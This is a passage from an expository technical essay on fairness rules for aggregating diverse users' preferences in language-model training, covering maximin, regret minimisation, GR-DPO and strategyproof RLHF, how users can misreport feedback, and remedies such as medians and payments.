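Maximin puts any gain to the worst-off person ahead of any loss to people who are better off. This does the most damage when hardly anything helps the worst-off person, who then stays worst off while everyone else keeps losing out. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave an early example in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). Some medical procedures might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces the rest of the population to poverty. As long as nobody else falls below the patients' level, maximin implies that society should fund them. Arrow also described someone who, for psychological or physical reasons, gets little pleasure from anything. Under maximin, that person could determine how a society distributes income while barely benefiting from the extra money.

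John Harsanyi gave another medical example in 1975. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with treatment. Harsanyi argued that maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, the less fortunate of the two. This result depends on how we measure fortune. If we count only remaining life, whichever patient goes untreated dies and scores zero, so maximin is tied between them and leximin favors the otherwise healthy patient. Arrow's example depends less on the measure because his patients remain the worst off whatever anyone does.

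### Rawls's reply

According to Arrow, Rawls considered such cases and dismissed them because he thought they would not arise in practice. Rawls assumed that society is *close-knit*, meaning that when the prospects of the better-off improve, so do those of the worst-off. Higher pay, for instance, covers the cost of training and encourages better work. Arrow thought the assumption was clearly false in general, since a government can cut top tax rates and welfare payments at the same time. He also pointed out that it undermines Rawls's own position, because maximin and the sum recommend the same policies if everyone's satisfaction rises together.

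A language model that gives everyone the same answers is not close-knit. The probabilities of its answers to a prompt add up to one, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. Users who want different answers therefore compete directly.

Rawls also restricted his principle to basic institutions, but this doesn't help a developer much. If a policy that answers millions of people counts as an institution, the principle applies and so does Arrow's objection. If it doesn't, the developer needs another argument for maximin.

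Rawls's other restriction is more useful. He compares people only by primary goods, such as rights and income, so someone who enjoys nothing is not worst off if they have as much of these as others. In Arrow's illustration, one person is content with water and soy flour and another is desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs, but they count as equally well off if their incomes are equal. A reward model measures how much a user likes what they get, which Rawls left out. To follow Rawls, a developer would have to measure things that nearly every user needs, such as accuracy or an answer in a language they can read.

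Even then, people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Arrow mentions a haemophiliac who needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. Equal incomes would leave that person worse off. Adding health to the list of primary goods helps, but then someone has to decide how much income a given amount of health is worth, which is about as hard as comparing satisfaction directly. Similarly, a chatbot can give a blind user and a sighted user equally accurate charts, but only the sighted user can read them.

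### Giving up 0.70 for 0.02

A small example isolates the problem. Suppose that a developer can choose policy P, policy Q or any mixture of the two.

| Policy | User A | User B | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Maximin picks P, so user B gives up 0.70 for user A to gain 0.02, a loss of 35 units for every unit gained. Leximin also picks P, because there is no tie to break. Even if the system can randomize, using Q with probability $q$, A gets $0.12 - 0.02q$, which is less than B gets at every value of $q$. Maximin therefore maximizes A's reward, which means setting $q$ to zero.

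The KL penalty softens this result. Suppose that P and Q each always give one answer, and that the reference policy gives the two answers equal chances. If only A's reward counts, the trained policy's odds in favour of P's answer are $e^{0.02/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, P's answer is 55% likely and B's average reward is 0.52. Training on the average of the two users' rewards would instead make Q's answer 97% likely and raise B's average reward to 0.88. A's preference is too weak to move the policy far from the reference policy, but B still loses a lot because B's preference has no influence.

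### How a noisy group absorbs training

Training can go wrong in a similar way when a group's choices are hard to predict. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and adjusts the policy until this reward predicts people's choices. For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

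$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-\beta h}\right), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Their version, GR-DPO, tries to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest. All groups start with equal weights, and each training step works as follows:

1. The system draws a comparison at random from the whole dataset.
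2. It multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by $e^{\eta \ell N/N_g}$. Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from that group.
3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
4. It updates the policy on that comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight times $N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups coming up less often, so a group's weight grows exponentially with its cumulative loss.

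This works well when a high loss means the system has neglected a group. In tests on artificial data, Ramesh and colleagues set up two groups with different preferences, different sizes or both. Their method had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary DPO and a version that corrects only for group size.

They also trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant with a squared loss. The worst group's loss and accuracy both improved, and the gap between groups narrowed. During training, the method gave more weight to the two groups whose choices the model had predicted worst at the start.

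Neither experiment included a group whose choices no policy could predict. The survey data left out much of the disagreement within countries, because each comparison paired a country's most popular option with another chosen at random, so even an option that won narrowly counted as a clear favourite.

Suppose instead that one group chooses between answers by tossing a coin, while another picks the same answer 90% of the time. The lowest possible average loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, for the first group and 0.325 for the second. Before training, $h$ is zero for every comparison, so both groups start at 0.693. No policy can lower the coin-tossers' loss, so the largest group loss cannot fall below 0.693. The untrained model is therefore already optimal by this measure, and serving the second group better would not improve the objective.

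In practice, training would make some progress for the second group while the weights were still nearly equal. But if the group's loss fell to 0.4, its weight relative to the coin-tossers' would then shrink by a factor of about 19 every thousand steps with $\eta = 0.01$.

What makes this worse is that, under the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose at random are indifferent between the answers. GR-DPO would give the most weight to the people who care least. (They might instead care a lot and choose carelessly, which the comparisons can't rule out.)

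The way Ramesh and colleagues set up the problem offers some protection. The prompt given to their policy includes a label for the user's group, and they prove that an ideal solution gives each group the policy it would get on its own. Groups then compete for training updates and for the model's limited capacity, but not over a single shared answer. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that a worst-case objective may be too conservative, and offer a version that mixes it with the average loss.

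### Zero points and group weights

Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can change the result of MaxMin-RLHF, which compares average rewards, but not that of GR-DPO, whose loss contains only differences between rewards. For example, adding 1 to both of A's rewards changes no predicted choice but makes B the worst-off user, so maximin switches to Q. A user who looks impossible to satisfy may therefore be content but have a reward model whose scores happen to be low.

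One way to set the zero point of each user's reward is to measure gains over the reference policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for safety scores. It requires a trained model to beat the reference policy by a set margin, so any constant added to the scores for a prompt cancels. In the example, a reference policy that mixes P and Q equally gives A 0.11 and B 0.55. Moving to P changes their rewards by +0.01 and −0.35, and moving to Q changes them by −0.01 and +0.35, so maximin applied to gains picks Q. But if the reference policy is P, moving to Q lowers A's reward by 0.02, so maximin picks P.

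The zero points matter because they affect how much weight each group gets. As the previous section explained, maximin with a KL penalty is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights $\lambda_k$ add up to one. For a single prompt, define the policy

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_k \lambda_k r_k(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the weighted reward and substituting it into the training objective gives

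$$\sum_k \lambda_k u_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z_\lambda - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The last KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. So the best policy for given weights is $\pi_\lambda$, the reference policy tilted towards answers with a high weighted reward. Maximin then uses the weights that make $\beta \ln Z_\lambda$ as small as possible. If all the weight falls on one group, the result is the policy that a developer would train for that group alone.

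Huang and colleagues state in an appendix that this always happens in MaxMin-RLHF. A simple case shows that it doesn't. Take two answers with equal reference probabilities, and set $\beta = 1$. Group 1 gives the answers rewards of 1 and −1, and group 2 gives them −1 and 1. If $\lambda$ is group 1's weight, then

$$\ln Z_\lambda = \ln \cosh(2\lambda - 1)$$

This is 0 when the groups have equal weights, and 0.43 when either group has all the weight. The solution is therefore an even split, which keeps the policy at the reference and gives both groups 0. With all the weight on group 1, its preferred answer would have a probability of 88%, and group 2 would get −0.76. The mistake probably comes from treating the policy as fixed. For a fixed policy, the weighted sum is linear in the weights, so putting all the weight on one group always minimises it. When the policy adapts to the weights, the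 function is curved, and its minimum can lie between the two extremes.

Their statement holds in one important case. The slope of $\beta \ln Z_\lambda$ with respect to a group's weight is that group's average reward under $\pi_\lambda$, so shifting weight from one group to another helps only if the other group's reward is lower. One group therefore keeps all the weight when it is still the worst off under its own favourite policy, which describes an insatiable user fairly precisely. With $\beta = 0.1$, A's favourite policy gives A a reward of 0.11 and B a reward of 0.52, so A has all the weight.

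An arbitrary zero point can put any group in that position. In the opposed case, subtracting a constant $c$ from both of group 1's rewards leaves the two groups' preferences equally strong and exactly opposed. But at $c = 1$, group 1's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.77, and the probability of its preferred answer rises from 50% to 75%. Once $c$ reaches about 1.52, group 1 has all the weight.

### Minimising the largest regret

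A natural remedy is to judge each user's reward against what that user could have had. A user's regret is

$$R_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u_i(\pi') - u_i(\pi)$$

and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Under P, A's regret is 0 and B's is 0.70. Under Q, A's is 0.02 and B's is 0. The largest regrets are 0.70 and 0.02, so the rule picks Q. If it can also mix the two policies, it uses Q 97% of the time and P the rest, which leaves each user with a regret of about 0.019.

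The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this rule in 1951 as a way of making decisions under uncertainty, and Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang adapted it to machine learning in 2022. The rule subtracts each user's best possible reward from that user's rewards, then applies maximin. Adding a constant to a user's rewards doesn't affect which option the rule picks, because the user's best possible reward changes by the same amount.

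The same idea works with losses. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) studies medical predictions for patients who have had different tests. Some groups have a high loss only because their tests contain little information, and training on the worst group's loss can waste effort on them. Konti and colleagues instead minimise the largest *excess loss*, $L_g(f) - L_g^*$, where $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss that the type of model can achieve for group $g$. The coin-tossing group would start with an excess loss of zero and the group that chooses consistently with 0.37, so training would focus on the consistent group.

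The difficulty is that nobody knows $L_g^*$. Konti and colleagues estimate it from the training data, by fitting several types of model to part of a group's data and testing the best of them on the rest. They then prove a reassuring result about errors in these reference losses. If the errors range from $\delta_{\min}$ to $\delta_{\max}$, the largest true excess loss of the resulting model is at most

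$$\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min}$$

above the best achievable, plus any error from imperfect training. Overestimating every reference loss by 0.10 does no harm, because it lowers every group's excess loss equally. If one estimate is 0.10 too high and another is 0.05 too low, the cost could be as much as 0.15.

The errors are likely to be uneven when groups differ in size. Konti and colleagues lower each estimate by a safety margin, which is wider for groups with less data. In one test on heart disease, with separate features for each hospital, this lowered the reference loss of a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027. The hospital then appeared to have much more room for improvement than the original estimate suggested, so an estimation error can again make a group look impossible to satisfy. The method's largest excess loss in this test was 0.219, worse than all four alternatives,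 which ranged from 0.178 to 0.201. Konti and colleagues consider the unreliable references a likely reason.

Results were better when the reference losses differed and were easier to estimate. On a US health survey with about 17,000 participants, the researchers gave three groups separate sets of features, and the estimated reference losses were 0.251, 0.285 and 0.323. The method's largest excess loss was 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the alternatives. The excess-loss objective may account for only part of this improvement, since the method also encourages groups to share what the model has learned.

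For a language model, a developer could estimate each group's best reward by training a separate policy for that group. This takes an extra training run per group, and the estimates would be least reliable for small groups, which are often the ones the developer wants to protect.

The developer also has to decide which policies count as possible. Suppose a policy R would give A 1.00 and B nothing, but the developer would never release it because its answers are dangerous. If the developer still counts R when calculating A's best reward, A's regret is 0.88 under P and 0.90 under Q. B's regrets don't change, so the rule selects P again. Regret protects B only if the best rewards are calculated without policies that nobody would deploy.

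### The cost in scale

Using regret makes the choice of policy depend on the units of users' rewards instead of their zero points. The table shows which policy each rule picks after a change to A's rewards, with the chosen policy's figure first. Lower regret is better.

| Change to A's rewards | Maximin | Largest regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P (0.12 to 0.10) | Q (0.02 to 0.70) | Q (1.00 to 0.32) |
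| Add 1 | Q (0.90 to 0.20) | Q (0.02 to 0.70) | Q (2.00 to 1.32) |
| Multiply by 100 | Q (0.90 to 0.20) | P (0.70 to 2.00) | P (12.20 to 10.90) |

Multiplying A's rewards by 100 raises A's regret under Q from 0.02 to 2.00. This exceeds B's regret of 0.70 under P, so the regret rule now picks P, as it would with any multiplier above 35. Maximin switches from P to Q, because A is no longer the worst-off user. Minimising regret therefore protects B from a user who is always badly off, but not from one whose rewards have a large scale. A's scale may be large because A cares intensely, because A exaggerates, or because of how the developer fitted the reward model. Normalising everyone's rewards to the same range would remove the effect of the multiplier, but it would also make A's range of 0.02 count as much as B's range of 0.70.

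The regret column matches the sum in every row because, when two users disagree about two policies, both rules compare what A loses under one with what B loses under the other. With more users, the rules can differ. If there are forty users like A and one like B, choosing Q over P lowers the forty users' total reward by 0.80 and raises B's by 0.70, so the sum picks P. The regret rule still picks Q, where the largest regret is only 0.02, because like maximin it ignores how many users are on each side.

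### Who should pay for expensive tastes

Low rewards can have very different causes, so A may not be the nuisance described so far. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed one cause, expensive tastes, in an argument against making people equally satisfied. His character Louis deliberately cultivates a taste for luxuries and is then less satisfied than other people with the same income. Equal satisfaction would require giving Louis more at the expense of people with cheaper tastes, which Dworkin thought was unfair. He argued that people should bear the cost of tastes they identify with, but not of disabilities or of cravings they wish they did not have.

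G. A. Cohen objected that many expensive tastes are bad luck. Someone may love photography without having chosen to, and may have no cheaper hobby they enjoy as much. Cohen thought that people should pay for expensive tastes they could have avoided, and that others should help pay for the rest. The two philosophers agree about Louis, but they disagree about someone who is glad to have an expensive taste they never chose.

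Chatbot users include people of both kinds. One user may be dissatisfied with every answer because they have come to insist on an elaborate literary style, and another because the model writes their language badly. Both could have A's rewards of 0.12 and 0.10, so a developer could not tell from the rewards which user is which. Maximin lowers B's reward to help either user, whereas minimising regret does not lower it for either one.

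That second result is harder to accept when the worst-off user has a real disadvantage. In the mortgage example, switching from the brief answer to the explained one raises Cleo's reward from 1 to 4 but lowers Ana's from 9 to 5. The largest regret is Cleo's 3 under Brief and Ana's 4 under Explained, so if the developer has to choose one answer, the regret rule picks Brief and leaves Cleo with 1. If the developer can mix the two, the rule gives the brief answer 57% of the time, which raises Cleo's average reward to about 2.3. But Cleo's claim is still weaker because even the best available answer does little for her.

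It seems reasonable to hold users responsible for a preference they could easily change, but not to hold Cleo responsible for not knowing what an amortisation schedule is. To apply that distinction, a developer would need to know why a user is dissatisfied, and comparisons of answers do not provide that information. Sometimes a developer can avoid the question by giving different users different answers. A's taste for elaborate prose takes nothing from B if only A receives it. Dworkin measured the cost of a taste by what other people give up to satisfy it, so A's preference is expensive in his sense only when A and B have to share a policy.

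## Users who misreport their preferences

A user whose reward looks low under every policy may be hard to please, or may be pretending. Maximin gives the most influence to whoever is worst off, so anyone who understands the rule has a reason to look worse off than they are. The utilitarian sum gives users a reason to exaggerate how much they care. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies both problems. It calls a training method *strategyproof* if no user can get a better policy for themselves by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other users report.

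### How a false report changes the choice

Like Chakraborty and colleagues, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of an option's features. Option *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and option *b* has features (3/4, 0). User 1 has weights (1, 0), so gets 0.50 from *a* and 0.75 from *b*. User 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2), so gets 0.50 from *a* and 0.375 from *b*. The lowest reward is 0.50 under *a* and 0.375 under *b*, so maximin picks *a*.

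Now suppose user 1 answers every comparison as a person with weights (1, −1) would. That person dislikes the second feature, so user 1's reward from *a* appears to be 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, while the reward from *b* still appears to be 0.75. The lowest reported reward is now 0 under *a* and 0.375 under *b*, so maximin switches to *b*. User 1's true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while user 2's falls to 0.375. The lie would be hard to spot, because under the Bradley–Terry model an honest user 1 picks *b* over *a* 56% of the time and a dishonest one 68% of the time.

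A policy can also mix the two options. If it gives *a* with probability $p$, user 1's apparent reward is $0.75(1-p)$ and user 2's is $0.375 + 0.125p$. These are equal at $p = 3/7$, so the maximin policy gives *a* with probability $3/7$ and *b* otherwise. User 1's true reward is then about 0.64, still more than 0.50, and user 2's is about 0.43.

Mixing weakens this lie, but user 1 can do better by reporting weights of (1/2, −1/2), in effect imitating an insatiable user. User 1's apparent rewards are then 0 from *a* and 0.375 from *b*. This makes user 1 look at least as badly off as user 2 under every mixture, so the rule always chooses *b* and user 1 gets the full 0.75.

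The matching example for the sum changes only user 2, whose weights are now (0, 1).

| Option | User 1, true | User 1, reported as (1, −1) | User 2, maximin example | User 2, sum example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *b* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |

With honest reports, the total is 1.00 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*. The lie lowers *a*'s total to 0.50, so maximizing the sum now selects *b*, and user 2 gets nothing. Mixing doesn't help user 2 here, because the policy that always gives *b* has the highest reported total.

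The same lie works on maximin because it makes user 1's reward from *a* look low, and it works on the sum because it makes the gap between user 1's two rewards look like 0.75 instead of 0.25.

Both examples leave out the KL penalty and assume enough data to estimate everyone's reported weights perfectly. MaxMin-RLHF applies maximin to groups of users, so a single user who misreports would first have to shift their group's reward model.

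### One liar against a hundred honest users

In another of their examples, one dishonest user destroys almost all the welfare that the sum could have achieved. Suppose there are 101 users, and each user's weight vector and each option's feature vector has length at most 1. Option *a* has almost 1 unit of the first feature only. A hundred honest users each put a weight of 0.01 on that feature, so *a* gives them a total welfare of 0.9999. Option *b* has 0.01 units of the second feature and almost 1 unit of the third.

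The remaining user cares only about the second feature, and nobody cares about the third. If this user claims to care only about the third feature, with the largest weight allowed, *b* appears to be worth 0.99995 to them. This is just above *a*'s total, so maximizing the sum selects *b*. The true total falls from about 1 to 0.01, all of which goes to the user who lied.

The paper defines welfare as the average reward, but the arithmetic in this proof uses totals. Measured as an average, welfare falls from 0.0099 to 0.0001. The loss is 99% either way, but the paper's claim that the loss is close to the largest possible reward is true only of the total.

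If weights have length at most $B$ and features have length at most $L$, no user can report a gap of more than $2BL$ between two options. The other users' combined loss cannot exceed the gap the liar reports, so the average loss with $k$ users is at most $2BL/k$, which shrinks as the population grows. The example looks so bad because the honest users care very little to begin with.

### Why strategyproof rules can lose so much

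Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a theorem that explains why a cleverer rule cannot simply remove these incentives. The theorem covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof training method would give us a strategyproof voting rule. They consider users who each get a reward of 1 from their favourite option, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. There are then two possibilities:

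- The method is a dictatorship. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks the dictator's favourite, for a total reward of about 1, when the other option would have given about $k$.
- Only two options can ever win. Everyone may get almost nothing from both of them, so the method achieves close to none of the available welfare.

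So no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best total, which is half with two users and 1% with a hundred. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the same limit holds for methods that randomise. A dictatorship looks even worse by maximin's standard, because everyone except the dictator gets almost nothing when another option would have given every user nearly 1.

If rewards are never negative, picking a user at random and giving everyone that user's favourite policy reaches the limit. Each user has a $1/k$ chance of being picked and getting their best possible reward, so the expected total is at least $1/k$ of the sum of those best rewards. That sum is at least as large as the total under any single policy, so the expected total is at least $1/k$ of the best total a single policy can achieve.

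This is a worst case over all possible preferences, and real preferences may be easier to combine. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that this random dictatorship and a separate vote on each pair of answers are both strategyproof. The theorem doesn't apply to separate votes because each has only two options and a user's overall reward is the average over all the votes. Each vote counts only which answer a user prefers, so exaggerating doesn't help.

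The paper also proves that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare. The share can fall below $1/k$ because the paper measures rewards relative to choosing at random, so they can be negative. The share becomes this small when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference in the opposite direction. That pattern did not arise in the paper's four datasets (kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers), where the loss was limited.

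Ordinary RLHF with pooled comparisons isn't strategyproof either. In the same framework, the policy depends on how often people choose each answer, so someone who slightly prefers brief answers does best by choosing the brief one every time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the related result that pooled training implicitly ranks answers by the Borda count. This voting rule scores an option by how many others it beats on each ballot, so voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

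### A median rule and the minority it ignores

Since strategyproofness is so costly in general, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method works as follows:

1. For each user, the system estimates the weights that best fit the user's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the users' weights. It considers every list of medians that the margins of error allow.
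3. It scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of these lists gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score.

Taking the median discourages lying. If three users' weights on a feature are −1, 0.2 and 0.5, the median is 0.2. The third user wouldn't change the median by reporting 50 instead of 0.5, and reporting less than 0.2 would move it further from their true weight.

This works only if a policy can set each feature independently, so that the achievable feature averages form a box. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight on that feature is positive and to its minimum if the median weight is negative. The assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, since an answer can't be very short and also explain every term.

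Options *a* and *b* violate it, because the option with more of the first feature has less of the second. Suppose three users have weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0.6) and (3, 0.9). The first user slightly prefers *b*, by 0.75 to 0.70. The median weights are (1, 0.6), which give *a* 0.80 and *b* 0.75, so the rule picks *a*. If the first user reports a weight of 3 on the first feature, the medians become (3, 0.6). Now *a* scores 1.80 and *b* scores 2.25, so the rule picks *b* and the first user again benefits from exaggerating.

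When the box assumption holds, the most that user $i$ can gain by lying is of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per user, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the user's comparisons reveal little about some of the possible policies. A small incentive to lie remains because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median. If users are honest, or exaggerate only in the direction they really prefer, average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

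$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of users. To keep it constant when the number of users doubles, each user has to make four times as many comparisons.

The median of users' weights doesn't always approach the average as more users join, so the first term may not vanish. The proof that it vanishes treats the median and the average as estimates of the same number, which is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically but wrong if they are skewed.

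For example, suppose that 60% of users have a weight of −0.1 on a feature, and 40% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, but the median is −0.1 however many users there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the median rule sets it to −1. For every five users, three gain 0.1 each and two lose 1 each, for a total of −1.7. Setting the feature to 1 would have given +1.7. The median ignores the minority's strong preferences, even though everyone reported honestly, because moving a weight further from the median does not change the median. This is also why it ignores exaggeration.

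### What it takes to capture each rule

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that a single user can manipulate a rule that uses minimums. Users state how probable each of two answers should be. All but one want 20% for the first answer and 80% for the second, and the last user wants 60% and 40%. The rule takes the lowest figure given for each answer, then rescales the two to add up to one. With honest reports, the lowest figures are 0.2 and 0.4, and the result is 33% and 67%. If the dissenter reports 13/15 and 2/15, the lowest figures are 0.2 and 2/15, and the result is exactly 60% and 40%. The same lie would work against a million other users, because the calculation doesn't depend on how many there are.

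Averaging the reports would be much safer in this case. With 1,000 other users, the dissenter could raise the first answer's probability from 20.04% to 20.08% at most. Reaching 60% would take 1,000 dishonest accounts.

This protection works only because nobody can report more than 100%. Rewards have no such ceiling unless the developer imposes one. A dishonest user would need many accounts to decide the sum under a ceiling, but without one, a single account with a large enough scale is enough. The table shows what a dishonest user can achieve under each rule when there is no ceiling.

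| Rule | One account that looks badly off | One account with an inflated scale | Many duplicate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Can change the choice | Helps only if it makes rewards look lower | Add nothing to the first |
| Sum | No effect | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Smallest largest regret | No effect | Can change the choice | Add nothing to the first |
| Median | No effect | No effect if a policy can set each feature independently; otherwise can change the choice | Can change the choice by shifting the middle |

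A developer can defend the utilitarian sum by capping the range of rewards each user can report and checking that each account belongs to a different person. These steps don't protect maximin, because one real person can manipulate it by misreporting rewards within an ordinary range.

Measuring gains over a reference policy helps more. Suppose the reference policy in the maximin example gives *a* and *b* equally often. Moving towards either option makes one user worse off, so maximin keeps the reference policy whether or not user 1 lies. However, any user can still block a change by claiming it would hurt them.

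### Malicious users and corrupted data

The dishonest users discussed so far are strategic, meaning they lie only to get answers they like better. A malicious user lies to do damage. In Park and colleagues' example, a strategic user wants a result of 60% for the first answer, and an honest report produces 33%. Reporting 100% would make the result 100%, which is even further from 60%, so the user has to exaggerate less. A malicious user could still report 100%, because getting a preferred result isn't the goal. Strategyproofness removes only the incentive to lie for a preferred result, so it doesn't stop malicious users. Protecting against them requires limiting how much any report can change the result.

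Worst-case training handles bad data poorly, even when the errors are accidental. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on whichever part of the data has the highest loss. On the COMPAS arrest records, its accuracy was lower and less stable than that of ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-off demographic group. Worst-case training became accurate and stable after they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training records that an ordinary model fitted worst. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got slightly worse and worst-case training got much worse.

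Their remedy is to discard a small fraction of the examples with the highest losses at each step, then apply the worst-case objective to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability, but the developer has to choose the fraction. If it is 5% and a group with unusual preferences makes up 4% of the data, the method could discard the examples from the people worst-case training was meant to help.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, bound the error that deliberate data corruption can cause. Even if an adversary inspects the data and replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of it with anything, the error is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so four times as much corruption doubles the bound. The result covers a class of models built on weighted sums of features and does not address conflicts between users.

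The closest experiments to the maximin example come from federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train one model together without sharing their data. *Federated Learning Meets Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) tested what happens when one participant overstates its loss. On census data, the participant representing people with PhDs added a constant to its loss. A method that minimises the largest loss performed almost as badly as if it had trained on the PhD data alone. In a second test, on images, the dishonest participant multiplied its loss instead, which affected every method that did not normalise the participants' updates.

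The added constant did not affect the paper's own method. The method searches for updates that improve the model for every participant at once, and it rescales each participant's proposed update to the same length, so participants gain nothing by multiplying their loss. But its accuracy on the census data was slightly lower when everyone was honest.

Methods for filtering out bad participants have a drawback similar to the median's. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that they often misclassify honest participants with unusual data as attackers and exclude them. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) found that methods designed for fairness are vulnerable to corrupted devices, while defences against corruption can discard rare but useful contributions. Their method gives each device its own model, with a penalty for moving too far from the shared one. Accuracy under attack was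 on average about 6 percentage points higher than with the strongest defence they compared.

Separate models also reduce the incentive to lie. A user whose reports affect only their own answers has nothing to gain from misreporting them.

### Paying for honest reports

If everyone has to share a policy, a developer can instead charge users for the effect of their reports on other users. Park and colleagues adapt a standard method from auction theory, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each user pays the amount by which their participation makes the others worse off, according to the others' reports.

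In the example for the sum, user 2 would get 0.50 from *a* if user 1 were absent. If user 1 lies and the rule picks *b*, user 2 gets nothing, so user 1 pays 0.50 to gain 0.25. If user 1 reports honestly, user 1 pays nothing, because the rule picks *a* anyway. In general, when the rule maximises the total, the payment aligns each user's interest with that total, so users do best by reporting honestly.

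The same payments don't work for maximin. In that example, the lie lowers user 2's reward from 0.50 to 0.375, so user 1 pays 0.125 and still gains 0.125. The total reward is higher under *b*, at 1.125 against 1.00, and the payments encourage user 1 to lie until maximin makes the same choice as the sum.

Payments also require rewards and money to be measured in the same unit. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as taxes, or that companies could adjust what they pay for feedback. Such payments are more realistic for hired annotators than for ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that most research on these incentives assumes contracted professionals, and instead proposes filtering and weighting unvetted users' feedback by its apparent quality.

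Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, encourage honest reports without payments by giving more weight to workers whose past reports were accurate. They cite evidence that people misreport for influence or money, such as forecasters who overstate the chance of rain and online workers who lie about their background to get better-paid tasks. Under their method, honest reporting is the best strategy, and the total error relative to the most accurate worker grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Under a median, this error grows linearly because the median never gives the most accurate worker full credit.

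Their method needs a correct answer that the platform can check later, such as whether a road was congested. The platform can't check users' taste in chatbot answers this way, and a user with unusual preferences would look like an inaccurate worker. Rawat mentions older payment schemes for answers that can't be checked, including the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

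Even when every user is honest, whoever collects the feedback can manipulate the result. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) uses existing ratings to simulate a collector who decides which person judges which item, based only on the content of the items and people's past judgements. Everyone rated the same number of items as before, and each item received the same number of ratings. On videos of road hazards, the collector could raise a model's predicted hazard scores by 3.6 points out of 100 or lower them by 3.5. On judgements of chatbot safety, the share of answers that a model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points in one set of items and by 5 in another.

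A strategyproof rule would not prevent this, because nobody misreports anything. Liu and colleagues found that fixing some assignments in advance, by a public rule that ignores past judgements, narrowed the collector's range of influence on the road videos.

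## The utility monster and the scale of rewards

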